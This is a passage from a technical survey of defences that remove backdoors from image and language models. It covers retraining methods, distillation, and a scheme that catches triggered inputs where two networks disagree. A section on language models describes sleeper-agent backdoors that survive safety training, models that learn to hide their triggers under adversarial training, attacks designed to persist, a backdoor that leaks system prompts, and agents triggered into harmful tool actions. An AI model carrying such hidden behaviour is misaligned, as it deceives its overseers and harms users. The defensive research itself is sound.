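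An attacker who expects this defence can add noise to the training images to make the backdoor resistant to it. Veldanda and colleagues tried this on eight networks, and after the defence the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 25.51%. The backdoor that needs both a red square and a yellow triangle became harder to remove (25.51%, up from 4.36%), while the sunglasses backdoor became easier to remove (19.8%, down from 35.22%). They had expected the attack to fail because the defender can always raise the learning rate, although the 3-point limit on lost accuracy restricts how far.

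### Disturbing the largest weights

Zhu and colleagues noticed that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have unusually large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, uses this to direct the changes. It is based on sharpness-aware minimisation, a general training technique that looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. The objective is

min over θ of [ max over δ of L_clean(θ + δ) ], where ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ

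The disturbance δ is the change to the weights that raises the clean loss most, within a limit set by ρ. T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so large weights can move further than small ones.

On each batch of clean images, the defender computes the gradient g at the current weights and uses it to approximate the worst disturbance:

δ = ρ · T²g / ‖Tg‖

The defender then computes a second gradient at the disturbed weights, θ + δ, and uses it to update the original weights θ. Because of the T² in the formula, the disturbance grows with the square of the weight, so if weights of 2 and 0.1 have the same gradient, the first moves 400 times as far. The second gradient therefore mostly reflects damage to the largest weights, and Zhu and colleagues found that it was larger for neurons more closely tied to the backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning also disturbs the network to expose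 its backdoor neurons, but then deletes them instead of retraining them.

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM with 2,500 clean images (5% of the training set) lowered the blended trigger's attack success from 97.71% to 4.91%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.44%. Over ten attacks, average attack success was 2.47% after FT-SAM and 38.81% after ordinary fine-tuning.

How well FT-SAM works depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Wei and colleagues trained backdoored networks with sharpness-aware minimisation itself, which places the backdoor in a flat region of the loss, where moderate changes to the weights don't disrupt it. With the strongest version of this attack and a blended trigger, attack success was still 91.93% after FT-SAM, compared with 82.17% after ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with the approximation above, since H is small in a flat region and a defender has to change the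 weights more to raise the backdoor loss.

### Pushing the classifier away from its old values

In the FT-SAM experiments, 10% of the training images were poisoned. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) tested rates from 20% down to 0.5% and found that backdoors planted with less poison were harder to remove. Ordinary fine-tuning worked at rates of 10% and above but mostly failed at 5% and below. With 1% poisoning, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.83% of the time after fine-tuning.

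They explain this in terms of the network's features, the numbers it computes just before its last layer. The last layer, or classifier, turns these features into a score for each class. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, triggered images had features clearly different from those of real target-class images, so retraining the classifier was enough to stop the network from assigning them to the target class. At 1%, the two groups' features overlapped, and no change to the classifier alone could separate them.

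The evidence for the overlap comes from two-dimensional plots of the features, which can distort distances, so Min and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, froze them and retrained everything before the classifier, which forced the features to change. Over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, this reduced average attack success to 15.11%, compared with 74.36% for ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell from 94.68% to 91.81%. When they trained the new classifier too, clean accuracy was 93.64%, but attack success was 52.60%.

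Factors other than the poisoning rate evidently matter too. Zhu and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10 and a closely related network, found that ordinary fine-tuning left the blended trigger at 82.22% even with 10% poisoning. Differences in training settings probably contribute.

Feature shift tuning, or FST, lets the classifier train but penalises it for returning to its old values. Write w for the classifier's weights, w₀ for their values in the suspicious network and θ for all the weights before it. The objective is

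min over θ, w of [ L_clean(θ, w) + α · ⟨w, w₀⟩ ], where ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding weights. It depends only on the angle between w and w₀ because the length of w is fixed. It is largest when the two are identical, zero at a right angle and negative beyond that. If the length were not fixed, training could make the penalty arbitrarily negative by making w longer. The constant α sets how much the penalty counts relative to accuracy on the clean images.

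The defender replaces the suspicious network's classifier with a randomly initialized one, keeps the other weights, and trains all of them together. After every batch, the defender rescales the new classifier's weights, w, to the length of the original classifier's weights, w₀. As the classifier turns away from its old direction, the earlier layers have to produce different features for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly. Min and colleagues would have preferred to push the triggered features away directly, but a defender without the trigger can't compute them, so they use the old classifier as a substitute.

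In a CIFAR-10 test with a blended trigger and 1% poisoning, ten epochs of FST on 1,000 clean images (2% of the training set) lowered attack success from 98.12% to 0.19% and clean accuracy from 95.13% to 93.59%. In the same test, attack success was 14.59% after a simplified FT-SAM. For BadNets at 0.5% poisoning, it was 43.04% after the simplified FT-SAM and 0.02% after FST. The highest attack success after FST in the 19 CIFAR-10 tests was 3.07%.

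One of those tests used an attack designed to defeat defences that rely on triggered and ordinary images having separate features. The attacker poisons very few images and adds others that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so that the features overlap even more. FST still reduced the attack's success rate from 83.03% to 1.37%. The attacker had not planned for the classifier being replaced, and an attack designed with that in mind might succeed more often.

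### Making distance the objective

The method of Wei and colleagues, distance-driven detoxification or D3, makes distance from the attacker's weights the main goal and treats accuracy as a condition:

max over θ of d(θ, θ₀), where L_clean(θ) ≤ ε

Three changes make this workable. First, a network far from its starting point can easily overfit a small clean set, fitting those images well and others badly. D3 therefore measures distance only in the linear layers, written θₛ, which in a ResNet means the classifier. Second, multiplying all the classifier's weights by ten would move them a long way without changing any label, so D3 keeps their overall size fixed. Third, because a strict limit on the loss is hard to enforce during training, D3 replaces it with a penalty:

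min over θ of [ −‖θₛ − θ₀,ₛ‖ + λ · max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε) ]

Wei and colleagues set λ to 10 and ε to 0.1. A clean loss of 0.1 roughly corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 90%. The network moves outwards while the clean loss is below this threshold, and the penalty pulls it back towards accuracy when the loss rises above it.

When the only linear layer is the classifier, this is closer to FST than it looks. If w and w₀ have the same length, then

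‖w − w₀‖² = 2‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩

so the largest distance and the smallest inner product are the same thing. The methods differ mainly in how they start and in when accuracy counts. FST begins with a random classifier and always tries to lower the clean loss, whereas D3 begins with the attacker's classifier and ignores the clean loss until it exceeds the limit.

With 10% of the training data poisoned and 5% of CIFAR-10's training set used as clean data, D3 reduced a blended trigger's success rate from 99.92% to 0.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.47% to 92.29%. D3 also worked against the backdoors placed in flat regions, reducing the success rate to 2.74% in the test where FT-SAM left it at 91.93%.

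D3's weakness is that a defender can't tell how well its settings work. When Wei and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 40 against the blended trigger, clean accuracy rose from 92.29% to 92.78%, but attack success rose from 0.22% to 23.36%. A defender comparing the two networks on clean images would prefer the one on which the attack succeeds more often. NNoculation's rule avoids this mistake by accepting the full loss of accuracy that the defender allows, and a similar rule would probably suit D3.

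The main comparisons for FT-SAM, FST and D3 report attack success and clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. D3 also produced the CIFAR-100 repair in which Song and colleagues found a large loss hidden in a single class.

### Language models after safety training and other fine-tuning

A language model normally learns to predict text in pretraining, and later learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers use this later safety training to shape the model's general behaviour. It might also remove a backdoor, although it does not specifically target backdoors.

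In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models, including one that made a model write code with security holes, and tested whether safety training removed them. Some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training against inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour), according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* by Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026). *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that the code backdoor remained active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

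The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to detect. This is probably because the training inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour didn't contain the real trigger, so the models learned to behave well on those inputs without changing their response to the trigger.

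Continued pretraining on clean text weakens a backdoor slowly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. They added poisoned text until a trigger reliably made the model switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

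Attack success declined at a rate that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poison into the training data. In one of three versions, it fell faster at first than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps. All three had started near 100%, so attack success just after poisoning doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last. The researchers draw no conclusion about which kind of mixing makes a backdoor more durable, because they tested only three versions.

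Fine-tuning for an unrelated task has given mixed results in 2026. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the backdoor makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from whoever deployed it. After the model was fine-tuned to classify news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model was 91.55% accurate on the news task, compared with 91.68% for a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given little reason to suspect a backdoor.

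How well retraining on clean data removes a backdoor can depend on the system, even when the trigger is the same. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a particular speaker's voice. Fine-tuning the speech-recognition model Whisper on clean recordings left the attack success rate at 2.3% or less. In a multimodal system using the language model Qwen2.5-3B, the same kind of training lowered the average rate only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

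Attackers can also design for persistence. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* describes an attack called P-Trojan, which chooses trigger words so that the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions. The reason this helps is simple. A small training step on clean data, with learning rate η, changes the backdoor loss by about

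−η · ∇L_clean · ∇L_backdoor

If the two gradients point the same way, their product is positive, so training on clean data lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. P-Trojan aligns the gradients only for the weights that represent words, so the formula applies directly to those weights and less certainly to the rest of the model.

### Retraining a language model against a suspected backdoor

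Huang and colleagues studied training meant to remove a backdoor that the defender knows nothing about. Their models were versions of Qwen3-8B acting as agents that could use tools, for example to delete files or transfer money. The hidden backdoor, A, made the agent take a harmful action when it encountered a trigger such as a place name or a particular language.

The defender first trains a second backdoor, B, into the model, choosing its trigger and response. The defender then removes B by training on examples that contain its trigger but show the correct behaviour, hoping that this also removes the original backdoor, A. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates a similar question by planting eight backdoors in a model, removing one at a time and measuring the effect on the others.

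In 115 experiments, adding backdoor B erased backdoor A about 56% of the time. In the other cases, A survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off B's action instead. Removing B then also removed most of the surviving A backdoors. A's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training examples showed the agent continuing with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs when they showed it pointing out the trigger and refusing the harmful action.

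Planting two to four hidden backdoors together made them harder to remove. Adding B erased only about 36% of them, but removing B still brought 19 of 21 below 5%.

These results are much more encouraging than those for safety training, but the two aren't directly comparable, because *Sleeper Agents* used different models, backdoors and training methods. Huang and colleagues also trained their agents to produce a set phrase when they recognised a trigger, and used the same phrase for all triggers of one type. Backdoor A never survived intact when backdoor B's trigger was of the same type, which they attribute to the shared phrase. A real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase, and the method might work less well without it.

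Traces of a backdoor can remain even when a repaired model responds harmlessly to the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model with a technique that estimates which words its intermediate layers are promoting. The model behaved normally when given the original trigger, but words related to that trigger still appeared among the candidates. It is not known whether such traces make the backdoor easier to revive in these agents. Song and colleagues cite two studies of repaired networks in which backdoors with a low attack success rate could later be reactivated.

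## Distilling a second network from the suspicious one

Retraining starts from the attacker's weights and aims to change them enough to remove the backdoor. With knowledge distillation, the defender can discard those weights and instead train a second network, called the student, to reproduce the outputs of the suspicious network, called the teacher, on a set of images. Engineers normally use this technique to compress a large network into a smaller one.

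The argument for distillation as a defence is that clean images contain no trigger, so the teacher never produces the attacker's chosen output while training the student. The student should therefore learn the task without the backdoor.

### The distillation loss

Distillation usually softens a network's class probabilities with a temperature, T. If z_k is the score for class k, the softened probability is

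p_T[k] = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a teacher with three classes sees a clean photograph of a stop sign:

| | Stop | Speed limit | No overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability at T = 4 | 54.3% | 25.7% | 20.0% |

An ordinary label, or hard label, for this picture would contain only the word "stop". The softened probabilities, or soft labels, also show that the teacher assigns a higher probability to a speed-limit sign than to a no-overtaking sign. A higher temperature keeps the classes in the same order of probability but gives the unlikely ones more influence on training.

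The student minimises the average, over the distillation images, of

Σ_k p_T^teacher[k] · ln( p_T^teacher[k] / p_T^student[k] )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. In the example at T = 4, a student that gave each class a probability of one third would have a loss of about 0.10. The formula doesn't include the true label, so the defender can use unlabelled images.

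The argument assumes that the student starts without the backdoor, that nothing in the distillation images activates it, and that the teacher's outputs on trigger-free images carry no trace of it.

### Distilling with unlabelled images

Yoshida and Fujino (2020) tried the simplest form of the procedure in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled a backdoored image classifier using clean, unlabelled data and report that the student performed as well as a network trained without a backdoor. A defender can also identify poisoned data by comparing such a student with its teacher.

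Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*. They made the student by copying the teacher and replacing a randomly chosen share of the weights in each layer with random values. An exact copy would have started with the backdoor, and a student with entirely random weights would have had to learn the whole task from a small set of images. In ResNet-18, the share rose from 1% in the early layers to 27% in the last two blocks, and was 10% in the final classifier. Overall, this randomised about a fifth of the weights.

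This pattern comes from plots of the features of one BadNets network. Randomising an early layer scattered the clean images but left the link between trigger and target class intact. Randomising a late layer partly broke that link and kept clean images of the same class together.

The tests covered six attacks, with 14 backdoored networks for each, and used 2,500 unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.74% to 91.59%. On GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, attack success fell from 97.48% to 0.54%, and clean accuracy fell from 97.91% to 97.05%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of labelled images left average attack success at 21.31% on CIFAR-10 and 54.87% on GTSRB.

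On CIFAR-10, the difference between fine-tuning and distillation was largest for a clean-label attack, which still succeeded 97.14% of the time after fine-tuning but only 1.81% after distillation. Image warping was the hardest trigger to remove from these networks, and still worked 9.86% of the time after distillation. Doubling the number of distillation images raised that rate to 16.67%, although more clean data should have lowered it.

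It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from distillation itself. Pang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's hard labels. On CIFAR-10, this left attack success at 2.77%, slightly lower than with soft labels, and clean accuracy at 90.50%, about a percentage point lower. Since the teacher classifies most clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, training on its hard labels is almost the same as fine-tuning on true labels. The main difference is that the student starts with some weights randomised.

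The random weights therefore probably account for much of the backdoor removal, with the soft labels mainly helping to preserve accuracy. This would agree with Min and colleagues' finding that a randomised classifier helps remove backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same partly randomised network on true labels would test this directly.

Which layers are randomised most has a fairly small effect. Randomising the same share of every layer gave 3.87% attack success and 91.39% clean accuracy, almost the same as the graded version, which randomises later layers more. Randomising early layers more lowered attack success to 2.11%, but also lowered clean accuracy to 86.30%.

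### Using images from another source

A defender may not have even unlabelled images similar to the network's training data, so Pang and colleagues tried cleaning CIFAR-10 networks, which recognise animals and vehicles, using images from other datasets.

| Distillation images | Average attack success | Clean accuracy | Most persistent trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (2,500) | 3.74% | 91.59% | Warping, 9.86% |
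| Traffic signs (2,500) | 17.99% | 82.59% | Warping, 83.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet (2,500) | 15.32% | 91.06% | Blended, 61.75% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes (20,000) | 9.71% | 91.99% | Warping, 22.60% |

Surprisingly, the student can learn to recognise frogs and lorries from a teacher's labels for unrelated photographs. Soft labels are more useful for these photographs because the teacher can't give a correct hard label to an object outside its classes. With Tiny ImageNet, soft labels gave 91.06% clean accuracy and hard labels gave 88.77%.

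Some serious failures don't show in the averages. Pang and colleagues suggest that some of the images resemble a trigger by chance. Their blended trigger is random noise, and photographs from the internet may also contain faint noise. The simple circles and triangles of traffic signs might set off a backdoor based on warping.

Attack success rose with the number of Tiny ImageNet or ImageNet images for the blended, striped and warping triggers, all of which change the picture only slightly. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Counting how often the teacher gives these images the target label would test it more directly.

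A backdoor can pass to the student when the distillation data are poisoned or naturally contain something like the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily rule this out. Attack success tended to fall when Pang and colleagues spread 2,000 images over more classes, so more varied images seem to reduce the risk.

### Aligning attention maps

The best-known distillation defence reverses the roles. In Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, the suspicious network is the student, and its teacher is a copy that the defender has already fine-tuned. The method, NAD, therefore doesn't rely on the student starting without a backdoor. It works as follows:

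1. Fine-tune a copy of the suspicious network on the clean set. This copy becomes the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from then on.
2. Take the original suspicious network as the student.
3. Train the student on the same clean set to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows where in the picture a layer responds strongly. It is not the same thing as attention in a transformer. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of activations for each of its C channels, written F_1 to F_C. At every position in the grid, the map adds up the squares of the activations:

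A(F) = Σ_i |F_i|²

If three channels output 0, 1 and 3 at some position, the map's value there is 0² + 1² + 3² = 10. Squaring gives the strongest activations the most weight. When Li and colleagues plotted these maps for a triggered image in a BadNets network, the network's response was concentrated on the corner with the trigger.

For each chosen layer, the loss compares the teacher's map with the student's after scaling both to length 1, so that only the pattern matters:

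L_NAD = ‖ A(F_teacher) / ‖A(F_teacher)‖ − A(F_student) / ‖A(F_student)‖ ‖

The full objective adds this to the ordinary loss on correct labels:

L_clean + β · Σ L_NAD

The sum covers three depths in the network, and β sets the weight given to the maps. Li and colleagues tested NAD with 5% of the training data as the clean set. They ran the reflection attack, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass, on GTSRB and the other attacks on CIFAR-10.

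| Attack | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After NAD | Clean accuracy, before and after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.18% | 4.77% | 85.65%, 81.17% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.76% | 19.63% | 81.24%, 79.16% |
| Blended | 99.97% | 36.60% | 4.04% | 84.95%, 81.68% |
| Clean-label | 99.21% | 75.08% | 9.18% | 82.43%, 80.34% |
| Striped | 99.91% | 9.18% | 2.52% | 84.36%, 81.95% |
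| Reflection | 95.16% | 14.38% | 3.18% | 82.38%, 80.73% |

The teacher is itself a fine-tuned network, so the fine-tuning column shows roughly how much of the backdoor it still has. The student keeps less of the backdoor than the teacher does, which the original distillation argument doesn't explain.

Li and colleagues suggest that the maps combine the effects of many channels, so they pass on the teacher's weakened response to the trigger more effectively than individual activations would. They also say that backdoor neurons receive a training signal from the maps even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be true of a neuron whose output F is exactly zero, because the derivative of F² is 2F, which is also zero. It could be true of neurons that clean images activate weakly.

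NAD may work partly because the student never fully matches its teacher. When Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its partly cleaned teacher. They recommend stopping once validation accuracy stops improving, for example after five epochs.

The teacher can also be a network trained from scratch on the clean set, which never had the backdoor. In a test on BadNets, such a teacher was only 61.21% accurate. Its student reached 74.53%, well below the 81.17% in the table, with attack success at 4.55%. Li and colleagues found fine-tuned teachers preferable even with 20% of the training data available.

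NAD needs a reasonable amount of clean data. With only 1% of the training set, the average attack success rate after NAD was 35.93%. The choice of β also matters. Li and colleagues used a different value for each attack, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level, which is similar to NNoculation's rule for choosing settings.

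The networks in these tests also had rather low clean accuracy to begin with, averaging 83.50%. In *DHBE*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2023) applied NAD to CIFAR-10 networks with about 95% accuracy, and it lowered their accuracy by more than four points.

*NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2023) extends NAD by training the student to match more aspects of the fine-tuned teacher: the correlations between channels in each layer, how these correlations change from one layer to the next, and the softened output probabilities. It also creates stand-ins for triggered images by changing clean images slightly until the student misclassifies them. Training then pushes the student's output on the altered image toward the teacher's output on the original.

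With 5% of the training data and the same six types of attack, NBA lowered average attack success from 98.57% to 1.52%, compared with 4.68% for NAD. Clean accuracy hardly changed, going from 81.08% to 81.14%. Using real triggered images instead of the stand-ins lowered attack success to 1.38%, so the defender would have gained little from knowing the trigger.

NBA's advantage over simpler methods is modest in these tests, because fine-tuning alone left attack success at only 7.45%. The contribution of each part is also hard to judge. Without the altered images, attack success was between 3.08% and 3.41% when the student matched one aspect of the teacher, between 3.86% and 4.62% when it matched two, and 2.55% when it matched all three. Differences of about a percentage point may be mostly noise.

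### Distilling without real images

A defender who has no suitable images can use data-free distillation, in which a computer generates the images or cuts them from an unrelated picture. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, tested whether this is safe. They trained CIFAR-10 teachers with ten different backdoors and distilled each one in four ways.

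None of the backdoors passed to the student when it was distilled on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. With the three data-free methods, three to eight of the ten triggers worked on the student more than 90% of the time.

Two of these methods search for synthetic images on which the teacher and student disagree, since the student learns the most from these. Once the student has learned the ordinary task, the backdoor is one of the main differences left between the two networks, so the search may produce something that resembles the trigger. If it does, the teacher labels it as the attacker intended, and the student learns to do the same.

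The third method used patches cut from a single real photograph. The teacher was not used to choose them and they contained no trigger, yet some backdoors still passed to the student. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's soft labels can transfer a backdoor by themselves. If so, trigger-free inputs do not guarantee a clean student. The patches might also have resembled some triggers by chance, as Pang and colleagues suspected of their outside images. Either explanation makes unfamiliar images riskier than clean images of the kind the teacher was trained on.

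One of the two safeguards Hong and colleagues propose is to shuffle the channels in the teacher's last few layers and see which images keep their label. Shuffling usually disrupts the recognition of ordinary objects, but a backdoor is more likely to survive because it relies on few channels. A score based on this test separated triggered images from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.984, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Training then avoids generating suspicious images or gives them less weight.

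The other safeguard comes late in training, when the defender searches for a single noise pattern that changes the student's outputs as much as possible across many images, then trains the student to ignore it. Hong and colleagues report that the two safeguards together reduce the transfer of backdoors while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary data-free distillation.

DHBE, the method of Yan and colleagues, builds a similar restriction into the whole of training. It uses two generators, one for images and one for possible triggers, and starts the student from the teacher's weights. Each round has three parts:

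1. Train the student on generated images, with and without generated patches.
2. Update the image generator to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree more.
3. Update the trigger generator to produce small patches that change the student's output more.

For a generated image x and a patch p placed at a random position, the student minimises

‖T(x) − S(x)‖₁ + λ · ‖S(x) − S(x + p)‖₁

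Here T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's class scores, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The first term makes the student imitate the teacher, including its backdoor. The second makes the student give the same answer with and without the patch. Yan and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and ran 15,000 rounds.

The argument for the second term is that a trigger changes an image much less than a real change of class would. The estimated distance between cats and dogs, the closest pair of classes in CIFAR-10, is about 283, measured as the total change in pixel values. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels in three colours can change an image by at most 75. The student can therefore learn to ignore such small changes and still tell the classes apart.

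On CIFAR-10, with three types of attack and three patch sizes, DHBE lowered average attack success from 87.31% to 1.59%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.95% to 94.27%. Without the second term or the trigger generator, data-free distillation left attack success at 50% on average and as high as 98% for some triggers, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' findings.

DHBE also did well in a harder test, in which Yan and colleagues put several copies of the BadNets trigger in the same image to check whether a repaired network still responded to it weakly. NAD's average attack success rate rose from 3.57% with one copy to 40.11% with four and 62.24% with nine, while DHBE's rose only from 0.05% to 0.28% and 1.20%. Testing with a single trigger can therefore miss much of what remains of a backdoor.

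These results apply to patches. The argument for DHBE's restriction wouldn't hold for a faint picture laid over a whole CIFAR-10 image. Such a trigger covers 3,072 pixel values, so at 10% opacity it could change them by up to 307 in total, more than the estimated distance between cats and dogs. Accuracy also fell more on a harder dataset, from 68.51% to 64.29% on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with a 5 × 5 trigger.

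### Language models

Plain distillation did much worse in a recent test on text. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of backdoor in BERT, with triggers ranging from rare words to a style of writing. On SST-2 film reviews, distillation with a small number of clean sentences lowered average attack success only from 95.95% to 92.91%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 66.53%.

Wu and colleagues say that the student learns both the task and the backdoor from its teacher. This is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which students that learned from clean images didn't acquire the backdoor.

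The student's initial weights may be a better explanation. In BeDKD, the student begins as an exact copy of the suspicious network. If the student in the plain distillation test did too, it had the backdoor before training began and didn't need to learn it from the teacher. It also already gave the same answers as the teacher, so the distillation loss started at its minimum, and only the part of the loss based on true labels could then change the weights.

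One way around this problem is to use a different teacher. W2SDefense, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes a separate BERT model on clean data for the task and uses it as the teacher. The suspicious model is the student, as in NAD. "W2S" stands for "weak-to-strong", because a small teacher is meant to correct a larger student. The method needs a lot of clean data because the teacher has to learn the task well on its own.

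BeDKD keeps the suspicious model as the teacher but tells the student when not to imitate it. It assumes that the defender has the poisoned training set, as well as a few clean examples. The defender first finds some likely poisoned examples by comparing the suspicious model with a copy retrained on deliberately wrong labels. Training then alternates between two steps:

- In "trust" distillation, the student learns from clean examples by minimising λ · L_hard + (1 − λ) · L_soft. L_hard is the loss on the labels, and L_soft measures how far the student's softened outputs and internal features are from the teacher's.
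- In "punish" distillation, the student trains on the suspected poisoned examples with the sign of the loss reversed. This pushes it away from the attacker's label and from the teacher's response.

In the main tests, Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and used 320 clean examples per class and 32 suspected poisoned ones. They compared BeDKD with W2SDefense on SST-2, OLID (social media posts labelled as offensive or not) and AG News (news articles labelled by topic). The table gives averages over six attacks, and the accuracy averages also include a model without a backdoor.

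| Task | Attack success, no defence | W2SDefense | BeDKD | Clean accuracy: no defence, W2SDefense, BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.95% | 27.25% | 1.79% | 90.27%, 90.48%, 90.60% |
| OLID | 97.81% | 17.61% | 1.27% | 80.56%, 79.78%, 81.97% |
| AG News | 99.19% | 3.34% | 0.81% | 93.63%, 93.95%, 93.52% |

W2SDefense did best on AG News, and its weaker results on the other tasks may be due to a less capable teacher. These tests don't show how well it cleans larger models, which is its main purpose, because the suspicious model was also a BERT model.

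Identifying poisoned examples accounts for part of BeDKD's success. When Wu and colleagues combined this step with ordinary distillation on SST-2, average attack success fell from 92.91% to 43.28%. Replacing ordinary distillation with the trust and punish steps lowered it to 1.79%.

The clean examples don't have to come from the original task's data. On OLID, when they came from a different hate-speech dataset, attack success was 1.02% and average clean accuracy was 81.67%. When GPT-4o wrote them, attack success was 1.54% and average clean accuracy was 79.42%. Average clean accuracy before the defence was 82.12%.

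Some of BeDKD's results look too good. On SST-2, attack success was exactly 0% for rare-word triggers, even though the repaired model misclassified almost 10% of clean sentences. A model that ignored the trigger would probably still give some of the triggered sentences the target label by mistake.

The punish step may instead have taught the model to avoid the target label whenever the trigger appears. An attacker could then use the same trigger to make the model misclassify sentences that belong to the target class. Measuring accuracy on those sentences with the trigger added would show whether this happens.

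## Finding triggered inputs where two networks disagree

A partly repaired network is often not safe to use alone. After Veldanda and colleagues retrained their face-recognition network on noisy images, the sunglasses trigger still worked more than a third of the time. But the repaired network can help find triggered inputs, because inputs that it and the original network label differently probably carry the trigger.

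Suppose a suspicious network and a repaired one nearly always agree on ordinary images, but the backdoor works much more reliably in the suspicious network. On a triggered image, the suspicious network gives the target class and the repaired network often gives something else. If attacks aren't too rare, most of the images on which the two disagree will contain the trigger. The defender can find these images without knowing the trigger, the target class or the correct labels.

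### Why a partial repair is enough

With the sunglasses trigger, the attack succeeded on 99.98% of triggered images in the original network and 35.22% in the repaired one, so the two networks disagree on about 65% of these images. A defender who only wants examples of the trigger does not need to find the other 35%.

Veldanda and colleagues ran the whole defence with each of their four versions of retraining. Each time, they collected the inputs on which the second network disagreed with the original and used them for another round of retraining. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate in the second network, and the second figure is the rate after the whole defence.

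| Second network | Sunglasses | Lipstick | Post-it note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, ordinary rate | 98.14%, 4.82% | 89.91%, 14.52% | 98.34%, 74.54% |
| Clean images, high rate | 75.29%, 1.01% | 74.49%, 24.17% | 36.79%, 0% |
| Noisy images, ordinary rate | 71.71%, 1.26% | 24.30%, 0% | 38.73%, 0% |
| Noisy images, high rate | 35.22%, 0% | 32.34%, 0% | 13.37%, 0% |

In all six cases where the second network's attack success rate was below 40%, the final rate was 0%. When the second network's rate was above 70%, the final rate ranged from 1.01% to 74.54%. In the first row, where the second network had hardly changed, the final rate was only 4.82%, but clean accuracy fell from 97.89% to 85.09%.

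The last round of retraining changes the second network too, so a better second network also starts that round with less of the backdoor to remove. The table doesn't distinguish this advantage from the benefit of collecting better examples.

### The deployed pair

NNoculation puts both networks into service and handles each input as follows:

1. Both networks label the input.
2. If the labels match, the system returns that label.
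3. If they differ, the system adds the input to the quarantine set and returns the repaired network's label.

Once the quarantine set holds 200 images, the defender uses it to generate triggered images for retraining.

Under these rules, the user always receives the repaired network's label. The suspicious network only helps to sort the inputs, so the pair is no safer than the repaired network alone. In the sunglasses case, about a third of attacks would still succeed while the quarantine set filled up. These attacks would not enter the set, because both networks would assign them the target class.

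### How much of the quarantine set carries the trigger

Let p be the share of incoming inputs that carry the trigger, t the share of triggered inputs on which the networks disagree, and c the share of clean inputs on which they disagree. The triggered share of the quarantine set is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·c)

The table uses illustrative values of t = 65% and c = 6%, which fit the sunglasses network reasonably well. The original network was right on 97.89% of clean images and the repaired one on 94.18%, so the two must disagree on between 3.7% and 7.9% of them.

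| Triggered share of all inputs | Triggered share of quarantine set | Triggered images in the first 200 | Inputs needed to collect 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 146 | about 1,120 |
| 4% | 31% | 62 | about 2,390 |
| 1% | 10% | 20 | about 3,030 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2 | about 3,300 |

When attacks are rare, most of the quarantine set consists of clean images on which the two networks disagree. With these values, triggered images outnumber clean ones in the set only if they make up more than about 8.5% of all inputs. The set also fills up when there is no attack, so a full set is not evidence of a backdoor.

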